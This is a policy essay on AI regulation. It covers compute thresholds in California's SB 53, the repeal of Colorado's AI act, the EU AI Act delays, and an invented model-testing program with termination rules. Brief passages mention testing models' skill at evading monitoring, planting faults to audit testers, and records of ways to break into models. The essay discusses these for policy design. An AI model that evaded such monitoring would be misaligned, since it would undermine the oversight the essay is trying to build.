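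A regulator can cheaply check whether a human review requirement works by using a seeded test. Companies would mix decisions known to be right or wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many of each the reviewers overturn. The reviewers must not be able to tell which cases are planted, as in tests of airport screeners. If reviewers with enough time and information still fail, the government should drop the requirement and put the effort into making the software more accurate. People may also value having a person hear their case for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Legislators can keep a rule on those grounds, but they should then stop calling it a safeguard against errors.

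### The 10^26 line

Rules for the most powerful AI models often apply only to those trained with more than a set amount of computing. The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach it.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule that the Trump administration withdrew that May, used the same threshold. The main law that now uses it is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as National Law Review explains. The federal FRONTIER Act would also adopt it. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

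Training compute is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and advises regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures. The laws have mostly adopted the filter without a quick way to update it.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. A commenter on that post pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's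 largest models to have used more.

Despite the disclosure, SB 53 still covers Anthropic if the company has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the law's computing threshold. Such a company counts as a frontier developer and must meet the duties that apply to the company as a whole. But it must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially changed *frontier model*, so a record-setting model trained below the threshold would seem not to need one. The law would not cover a new company that reached the frontier using only efficient models below the threshold.

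When California passed the law, the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that more and more models would exceed the threshold as computing got cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25. Both problems can occur at once, because a fixed threshold can miss an efficient frontier model while covering an inefficient one that is much less capable.

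Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would help for a while. It would cover many of the models that Kaplan described, but also many that pose little risk. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposal for that threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said it was about 100 times below the computing used for leading models and would burden smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the first objection, since some leading models are evidently much closer to 10^25 than that, but it doesn't address the burden on smaller developers. The new threshold would also become outdated. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years.

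Other tests have their own weaknesses:

| Test of which models to cover | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | In part, from chips and electricity use | Misses efficient models |
| Pretraining loss | It can be forecast | Hardly, since companies use different data | Misses gains from later training |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | Results come late and tests wear out |
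| Size of the developer | Yes | Yes, from company accounts | Misses small firms with strong models |

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that companies use it to set shared limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called it an excellent research tool with drawbacks as a limit. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would also encourage companies to do more training after the first stage, which Kaplan thinks could bring its own safety risks.

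Anthropic would prefer a rule that combines independent evaluators inside the companies with tests of the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and its role in developing new AI. Anthropic would be subject to any such rule, so its preference deserves some caution, but the figures support the objection to relying on one number.

SB 53's compute threshold determines which companies must publish reports. The threshold is obsolete and needs replacing, but its flaws don't show that the reports are useless, and they don't justify repealing the law. The simplest replacement would keep the compute test for identifying companies, then apply the reporting duty to any model from a covered company that matches the abilities of its covered models. The EU already has a similar provision. The European Commission can put a model below the EU's compute threshold in the same category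 as those above it because of its capabilities. Developers above the threshold can also argue that their model doesn't belong in that category.

California will find it harder to change course, because legislators removed a provision in an early version of SB 53 that let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature every year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Under the law, the department is to favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). Those aims are sensible, but all three favour measuring computing power over measuring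 capability, so they do not correct the fault that Kaplan's disclosure exposed.

### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act before it took effect. The act was meant to protect people from discrimination by software that makes important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, and it imposed duties on the companies that build and use that software. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to revise it. They postponed its start from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI sued to block the act in April 2026, and the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026).

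The replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its results. So Colorado restructured its rules, though parts of the old law ended for good. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that, as of early October, the lawsuit over the old law was continuing and had left enforcement suspended.

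Evidence about whether the 2024 act worked can't have played any part in its repeal, because the act never had an effect to measure. Colorado repealed it because of the expected burden on business, the lawsuit, and political opposition that began the day it was signed. Even the evidence on cost is thin. In October the Chamber of Commerce complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules under the new law would cost. The Chamber wants lighter rules, but it is right that nobody can judge how burdensome the rules are without an estimate of their cost.

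The EU's "Digital Omnibus" on AI postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products to August 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) explains that the duties themselves, including human oversight, stay the same. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI started in August 2026 as planned. The Omnibus also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images.

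The European Parliament said in *AI Act* (2026), its press release on the June vote, that the changes were meant to support companies while keeping the law's main provisions. When the Commission proposed the delay in 2025, it also argued that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late. That is a good reason to wait, since it makes little sense to punish a company for failing to meet a standard that doesn't exist. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, dismissed the changes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) as mostly cosmetic and said that Brussels had only given itself more time.

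Here too, nobody had evidence on whether the duties reduce harm, but the European Commission had estimated their cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the estimate as €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. At the midpoint of about €32,000, the duties would pay for themselves if they prevented seven wrongful rejections per hiring system, assuming each one costs the applicant €5,000. That might be easy for a system that screens 50,000 people but impossible for one that screens 50. The debate over the delay focused on cost, but whether the duties are worth their cost depends at least as much on how many wrongful rejections they prevent, which nobody had estimated.

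### Testing a rule before repealing it

A legislature that wants to measure how much a rule reduces risk has to plan a comparison before the rule starts, because a rule that applies to everyone on the same day leaves nobody to compare with. SB 53's defenders see the law partly as a way to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that acting early may entrench ineffective policies while waiting may leave people exposed, and it presents the law's disclosures as a way to inform later rules. Disclosures can reveal what companies do and how models fail, but they can't by themselves show what would have happened without the law.

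Phasing in a rule can show whether it reduces risk. Suppose a city with 400 large employers starts requiring audits of hiring software. It randomly selects half of the employers to comply in the first year, and the rest comply in the second. During the first year, researchers send every employer matched applications from invented candidates whose names suggest different races. If the audits work, the racial gap in responses should shrink faster among the employers that have been audited.

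The number of applications needed is large but manageable. If about 20% of applications get a reply, and the audits would narrow a four-point racial gap to two points, researchers would need roughly 50,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if results varied a lot between employers. Economists have already run an experiment on that scale, sending about 83,000 applications to large US companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022).

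Many laws already start in stages, which weakens the objection that drawing lots is unfair to employers who have to comply first. The EU now has two start dates for high-risk systems, eight months apart, but it assigned them by type of system. Comparing the two groups would therefore mix the effect of the rules with the differences between products such as hiring tools and medical devices. Assigning the dates by lot within each type would have taken little effort and given a much better estimate of the rules' effect.

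The next best method is to compare places, as the calorie study did when it used Newark, which had no labels, to estimate what would have happened in New York without them. Colorado's new law and California's rules on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027, while many other states have nothing similar. Researchers could compare complaints, refusals and successful appeals in those two states with the same figures elsewhere, before and after that date. They would have to collect the figures for the earlier period this month. As with model testing, the comparison would understate the effect if national companies changed their procedures everywhere.

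Randomly assigning companies to a rule and comparing states with and without it both work poorly for rules about frontier models. Only a handful of companies build these models, which is too few to randomize. Each company releases the same model in every state, so there is no unaffected state to compare with. Evaluators have to plant known problems and test whether the required procedures catch them, or check whether companies with a published safety plan follow it when doing so is expensive.

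Some laws require officials to review them. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. It must propose any necessary amendments, taking account of AI's effect on health, safety and fundamental rights. Unlike an expiry date, this duty leaves the law in force if the report is late or unread.

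The delay has made the first review, due by August 2029, less useful. Under the original timetable, the duties on stand-alone systems would have been in force for three years by then. Now it will be 20 months, and only 12 for the duties on products. Unless the EU also postpones the review, it will mostly cover the period in which companies were getting started. The extra time could still be valuable if the Commission used it to record how often high-risk systems make harmful mistakes before the duties begin.

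California's yearly review is more frequent but much narrower. It covers whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are up to date, but not whether the reports those developers publish make anyone safer. The state could add that question to the review without changing any company's obligations. It has reason to do so soon, because in November *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. A useful review would specify in advance the harm the rule should reduce, the data that would show a change, and someone other than the regulator to analyse that data.

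## Writing a termination rule that is credible and hard to abuse

Even if a legislature specifies the evidence that would count against a program, a later government still has to act on that evidence. A termination rule is a promise, made before anyone knows the results, to end a program if it fails certain tests and keep it if it passes. The people who write the rule can't bind the people who later apply it, and those people may have sensible reasons to break it.

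### Why a well-meaning government breaks its own rule

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained this problem with the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses exist, building dams is better than letting them flood. Builders know this, so they ignore the announcement. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best in advance but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

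A promise to be generous, such as a patent, has the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, the public gains most if every company may copy it, but a government known for allowing that would get fewer new drugs.

In a termination rule, the government promises to close a failing program even though it has already hired and trained the staff, and to keep a working one long enough that specialists will risk their careers on it.

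A government can be tempted to break its promise to close failed programs, even if doing so loses money overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that a testing program is worth $100 million if it works. If it fails, the government can rescue it for a net gain of $10 million or close it and gain nothing, so rescue is the better choice once a program has failed. But managers who expect a rescue take less care, so their programs fail 60% of the time, while managers who expect closure fail 20% of the time. A government that always rescues can therefore expect $46 million per program (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10), and one that always closes can expect $80 million (0.8 × 100).

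The threat is worth making only if it changes what managers do. In this example, it has to bring the failure rate below 54%. A program built on a wrong theory will fail however hard its managers work, so the threat achieves little there. This is a reason to allow one attempt at repair, but not unlimited attempts.

Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers don't have to be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. Real ministers also face blame and the cost of closing a program, which make the promise even harder to keep.

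### Making a rule expensive to ignore

Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everyone notices when a government departs from one. They also suggested that changes to budget and monetary rules take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. But fixed rules work badly when something unexpected happens, and later reforms relied more on the judgment of independent bodies. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) describes how New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro area handed monetary policy to independent central banks with objectives set in advance. The economist David Henderson sees the US Constitution, enforced by independent courts, as another answer to the same problem.

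A termination rule can be both credible and hard to abuse if the law publishes the pass marks and an outside body decides whether the program met them. The law can also close failed programs by default, as in the base closure process, so that keeping one takes a vote.

A 2010 American budget law shows how little a default can achieve when legislators dislike the result. The law requires the president to order automatic spending cuts if new laws add to the deficit over a set period. Congress has passed many such laws, but no president has ever had to order the cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026), Congress exempted all or part of 82 measures and passed five laws that wiped out the running balance. Together these removed about $17 trillion from the ten-year tally. Emergencies, which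 the 2010 law exempted from the start, account for only 12% of that, while exemptions written into later laws and the five resets account for 86%.

Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, had a formula that automatically cut doctors' fees. Congress blocked the cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014 and replaced the formula in 2015, according to the American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*. By then the delayed cuts had built up, and Brookings' *A primer on Medicare physician payment reform and the SGR* warned of a 21.2% reduction that April. Some of these cuts would have been harmful, and the threat of them may have discouraged some spending. But a legislature can cancel an automatic cut it enacted by adding a sentence to a bill it already plans to pass.

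Closure by default has worked better in Ohio, where a law that took effect in 2008 automatically closes charter schools (publicly funded but independently run schools) after repeated bad ratings. *Charter school closure and student achievement* (Carlson and Lavertu, 2016) used the law's cut-off to estimate the effect of closure, since schools just above and below it should otherwise be similar. Pupils at the schools marked for closure eventually gained 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in reading and mathematics. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average pupil past about 10% of their peers.

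Closing schools has not always helped their pupils. The National Education Policy Center cites a study of 18 closed Chicago schools that found no clear effect on achievement, and another of a high school whose pupils did worse after it closed. Pupils presumably gain only if they move to a better school, so a termination rule should account for what will replace the program.

Ohio's law was also easy to evade. *Avoiding Accountability* (DePaoli and van Lier, 2013) found that seven of the 20 schools the state listed as closed were still operating under new names. Eagle Heights Academy closed in June 2010, and Southside Academy opened at the same address that August with 36 of the same staff. The law restricted the schools' boards but did not penalise their management companies. One renamed school did improve, though, and had a rating of "Effective" by 2012.

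The law has since become a minor cause of closures. The Fordham Institute's *Reinventing Ohio's Charter School Sector, 2015–2023* (2023) reports that only one of the 112 charter schools that closed between 2015–16 and 2021–22 did so because of the law. Many closed because the organisations that license them acted first. The Fordham Institute had earlier suggested that the threat of closure under the law may at first have prompted some of them to step in. The state also gave schools a three-year reprieve and suspended the law during the pandemic. The Ohio Department of Education's *2024-2025 Community Schools Annual Report* now counts 15 schools as at risk.

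A government can also promise a failed program's money to a named recipient in advance, which gives that recipient a reason to insist on the closure. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Sunset Act* (1985) mostly does not do this. An abolished agency's unspent appropriations lapse, and its dedicated funds go into the state's general account, so nobody in particular gains from the closure. A named recipient would also benefit from a false finding of failure, so it should have no part in the tests.

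### AI proposals with a built-in review

People with very different views of AI have proposed reviews or expiry dates. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy that would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have to take part in order to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As of February 2026, Congress had not enacted the bill.

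The senators intended the program to lead to more oversight. The Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days and update the recommendation every year. The options could include licensing, a new agency or even nationalisation. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, supported the bill and found only small flaws.

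Frazier, who worries more about regulation slowing progress, also wants expiry dates and independent evaluators. He warns that legislators may promise a later review to win over a bill's opponents, then make the law permanent after a poor review. If a law can't have an expiry date, he recommends regular reviews, though these have a mixed record. Nine US agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of them. The Harvard economist Joseph Aldy suggested that when agencies issue a major rule, they also publish a plan for reassessing it.

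San Joaquin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers of AI benchmarks write a retirement plan when they create the benchmark. They also propose that the EU's AI Office keep lists of retired tests for dangerous capabilities.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't specify what result would count as failure or who would take over the program's records and staff. Frazier and San Joaquin et al. call for criteria but don't give numbers.

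### An invented example of a complete rule

Suppose a country creates a National Model Testing Program with a budget of $50 million a year. (The program and all its figures are invented.) Its purpose is to find dangerous faults in advanced AI models before release and get developers to fix them. The law that creates it lists three claims to test:

| Claim | Data and who holds it | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
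| Testers find dangerous faults | Results on 40 planted faults, held by an outside laboratory | 28 or more found | 24 or fewer found |
| Serious findings are new to the developer and arrive before release | Developers' sealed lists of known faults and the dates of reports, held by the national audit office | 30% or more | Less than 10% |
| Developers fix the serious faults | Retests after 90 days, held by the outside laboratory | 70% or more fixed | Less than 40% fixed |

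Any result between the two marks is unclear. A program that really finds 80% of planted faults would pass the first test about 96% of the time and fail it 0.3% of the time. One that finds only half of them would fail 92% of the time and pass 0.8% of the time.

The first two-year review period begins when the program finishes testing its first real model. A review board assesses the program at the end of each period and publishes its findings within three months.

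If the program passes on all three claims, it is renewed for two years without a vote, and its budget is adjusted for inflation. If it fails on either of the first two, it has one year to make repairs before a new set of tests. During that year it can warn people about faults but can't tell anyone that a model passed, which limits false assurance. A second failure closes the program a year later unless the legislature passes a separate law to keep it.

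If the program fails only the third claim, the cause may be its lack of power over developers. It then gains the right to publish unfixed faults, without details that would help attackers. If developers are still ignoring its findings by the next review, that counts as a failure.

A five-member board applies the pass marks but can't change them during a review. The audit office, the statistics office, the academy of sciences and the highest court each appoint one member, and the governing and opposition parties jointly appoint the fifth. The program or a developer can appeal within 30 days to two judges and a statistician, who have 60 days to decide. They can correct a counting error, a breach of the rule or a decision made without the necessary data, but they can't replace the board's judgement with their own.

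Much of the rule's handover section can follow Texas, where an abolished agency keeps its full powers for a year while it concludes its business. Its contracts remain valid, and pending court cases continue. The governor can choose another agency to take its property and records and to administer any laws that remain in force. The state must make a reasonable effort to find the agency's staff other jobs.

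When a model-testing program closes, its records should go to an agency that can protect them, because they would include ways to break into models. Before closing, the program should tell developers about every fault it has not yet reported. The law should also specify whether developers must then submit models to another agency or can stop submitting them.

After closure, $45 million a year goes to improving computer security at hospitals and power companies. For three years, the other $5 million pays a small group of former testers to stay available and an outside team to watch for harm. The legislature would have to vote on restarting the program if a kind of fault it used to look for caused serious harm, or if a new method found at least 28 of 40 fresh planted faults. The restarted program would be subject to the same rule.

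The outside team is there because a wrongful closure is otherwise hard to notice.

### Three ways the review could go

Suppose the program finds 19 of the 40 planted faults in its first review, and 21 after a year of repairs. It closes a little over four years after the clock started, having spent about $215 million. That is a lot for a program that never worked, but the repair year reduces the risk of closing a good program because of bad luck. If the two rounds were independent, a program that finds 80% of faults on average would fail both by chance about once in 116,000 cases. The repair year costs about $50 million. If a successful repair produced a net benefit of $100 million a year for five years, the attempt would be worthwhile even with a one in ten chance of success.

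Suppose the program finds 26 faults, an unclear result. The outside laboratory then plants another 40 within six months, and the program passes if it has found at least 53 of all 80. After finding 26 in the first round, a program with a true detection rate of 80% would pass about 98% of the time, while one that detects half of faults would pass only 2% of the time.

The second claim is harder to settle. If five of the program's 25 serious findings were new and on time, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%, a range that includes both passing and failing. Planting more faults won't narrow that range, because the number of real findings depends on how many models companies release. After an unclear result, the program continues for two more years on the same budget. A second unclear result on the same claim counts as a first failure and starts the repair year. A government that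 thinks wrongly closing the program is worse than wasting $50 million a year could reasonably allow a third try.

In the last case, the program finds 34 of 40 faults and meets every pass mark, but a new government has promised to abolish it. Because the program renews automatically, the government has to act publicly to end it, against a published finding that it works. If the government changes the pass marks, the changes take effect only at the following review, an idea borrowed from Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay.

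The government might cut the program's staff and wait for it to fail. To prevent this, the rule doesn't count a failure if the budget or staff has fallen by more than a third since the last review, and it requires a vote on the whole program. If a board seat stays empty for 60 days, the audit office fills it.

None of this can stop a determined majority in the legislature, which could repeal the whole rule in one line of a budget bill. The Texas act expressly lets legislators end an agency before its scheduled date. The rule must at least be in a law, unlike the duties of the US testing centre.

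### Ways to cheat

The program's staff could learn to recognise planted faults and focus on those. The board should therefore change the team that plants them and, with developers' help, hide some in models submitted for ordinary testing. Staff could also report everything that looks odd, so the program can pass only if outside engineers reproduce at least four-fifths of its reports. And they could concentrate on small faults that developers are happy to fix, so the same engineers should rate how serious each fault is before anyone knows whether the developer will fix it.

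A developer that wanted the program closed could also cheat by filling its sealed list with hundreds of vague suspicions, so that no finding looked new. An entry should count only if it includes the steps needed to reproduce the fault.

Ohio's schools show two more ways a program might evade a termination rule. One school closed a year before the law would have applied, then reopened with much of the same staff. Bellwether (2014) also pointed out loopholes for schools serving particular groups of pupils. Under the invented rule, any body that takes over most of the program's staff or its main duty within three years inherits the program's record and must take the test within a year, even if the program closed voluntarily or has a new official purpose.

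**Pass marks.** Whoever sets the pass mark can decide the result in advance:

| Faults needed to pass, out of 40 | Chance of passing if the program finds 50% | Chance of passing if it finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 28 | 0.8% | 96% |
| 36 | Almost 0% | 8% |

Supporters of the program would be tempted to choose 16 and its opponents 36. Either number could sound reasonable in a speech, so the law should include a table like this one. Someone could also leave the mark at 28 but plant very easy or very hard faults. To check for this, the outside laboratory should give the same faults to a separate team of testers. If that team finds all 40, the set is too easy to show much about the program.

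When someone withholds evidence that a review needs, the consequence should depend on who withheld it. If the program withholds data from the board, the board should count the claim concerned as failed. If a developer refuses access, the program should publish the refusal and the board should leave that developer's model out of its calculations. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would go further and fine such developers at least $1 million a day.

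It is harder to decide what should happen if the ministry withholds data. Counting that as a failure would let a minister who opposes the program close it by withholding data, while postponing the review would let a minister who supports the program protect it even if it is useless. The board can always test the first claim without the ministry's data, because the laboratory can plant faults in models that anyone can download. The other two claims can wait for up to a year. The board also needs the right to see confidential records, which the Texas commission has.

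A board chosen by AI companies might close a program because the program was good at finding faults. The Texas Legislature bars people from serving as public members of its commission if they or their spouses work for a business regulated by an agency under review, or own more than 10% of one. That limit is far too high for AI companies, since 9% of a company worth $500 billion is $45 billion. Members of the invented board can't own any shares in a developer or work for one during their term or for two years afterwards. They also can't work for the testing program during that time, because people with ties to it could be biased in its favor.

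Strict limits on conflicts of interest will exclude many of the people who understand AI testing best from the board. The board can still hear their advice in public without giving them a vote. It mainly has to decide whether the tests followed the rule and whether the program met its targets, so it needs good statisticians more than people who have built AI models.

### Does a termination rule help the opponents of oversight?

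The strongest argument against termination rules is that they give opponents of oversight a date to organise around, an official number to quote and a legal process for closing the program. "The testers missed 14 of 40 dangerous faults" would make a damaging headline, even though the result counts as unclear.

Texas shows how a termination process can become part of a wider political campaign. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature proposed renaming the Sunset Act the "Texas DOGE Act", after the Trump administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency. The review criteria matter more than the name. When the commission reviews an agency that licenses an occupation, Texas law requires it to consider whether the licences protect people from a "present and recognizable harm", which excludes "speculative threats". A program meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened would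 probably fail this test, however good its testers were, though the test may be sensible for hairdressers' licences.

Supporters of termination rules can reply that governments also end programs without such rules, often for worse reasons. Congress let the chemical security program lapse because it left the vote too late, and it closed its technology office even though the office had not received a bad evaluation. Among US agencies, a change in the president's party predicts closure better than any known measure of performance. A rule would at least give decision-makers some evidence.

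This reply is only partly convincing, because a termination rule adds a new way to end a program without removing the old ones. Suppose politicians end 4% of working programs each year for reasons unrelated to the programs' work, which is close to the average rate at which US agencies end for any reason. After ten years, 66% of them would survive. Now add a review every two years that wrongly ends 2% of working programs, perhaps because the pass marks are badly chosen. Only 60% would then survive. To offset this, the rule would have to cut the annual political risk from 4% to 3%. Publishing a program's pass might do that by making a good program embarrassing to close, but nobody has measured whether it does.

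The objection is much stronger against a rule that closes a program automatically if it fails but requires a vote to keep it if it passes. Ordinary sunset clauses are even worse in this respect. The invented rule therefore renews a successful program by default, and supporters of oversight should be wary of any rule that doesn't.

There is also little evidence that these rules lead to better decisions. The evidence from Ohio is the most encouraging, but a school has many pupils who take tests every year, while an AI testing program might examine only a few dozen models. And some of a program's most useful work may be hard to count. The program might make developers more careful before they submit a model, or its staff might be needed urgently after an accident. Managers who know that the program's survival depends on 40 planted faults will be tempted to neglect this work. If a program's value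 lies mostly in such work, a regular independent review without automatic closure would probably be safer.
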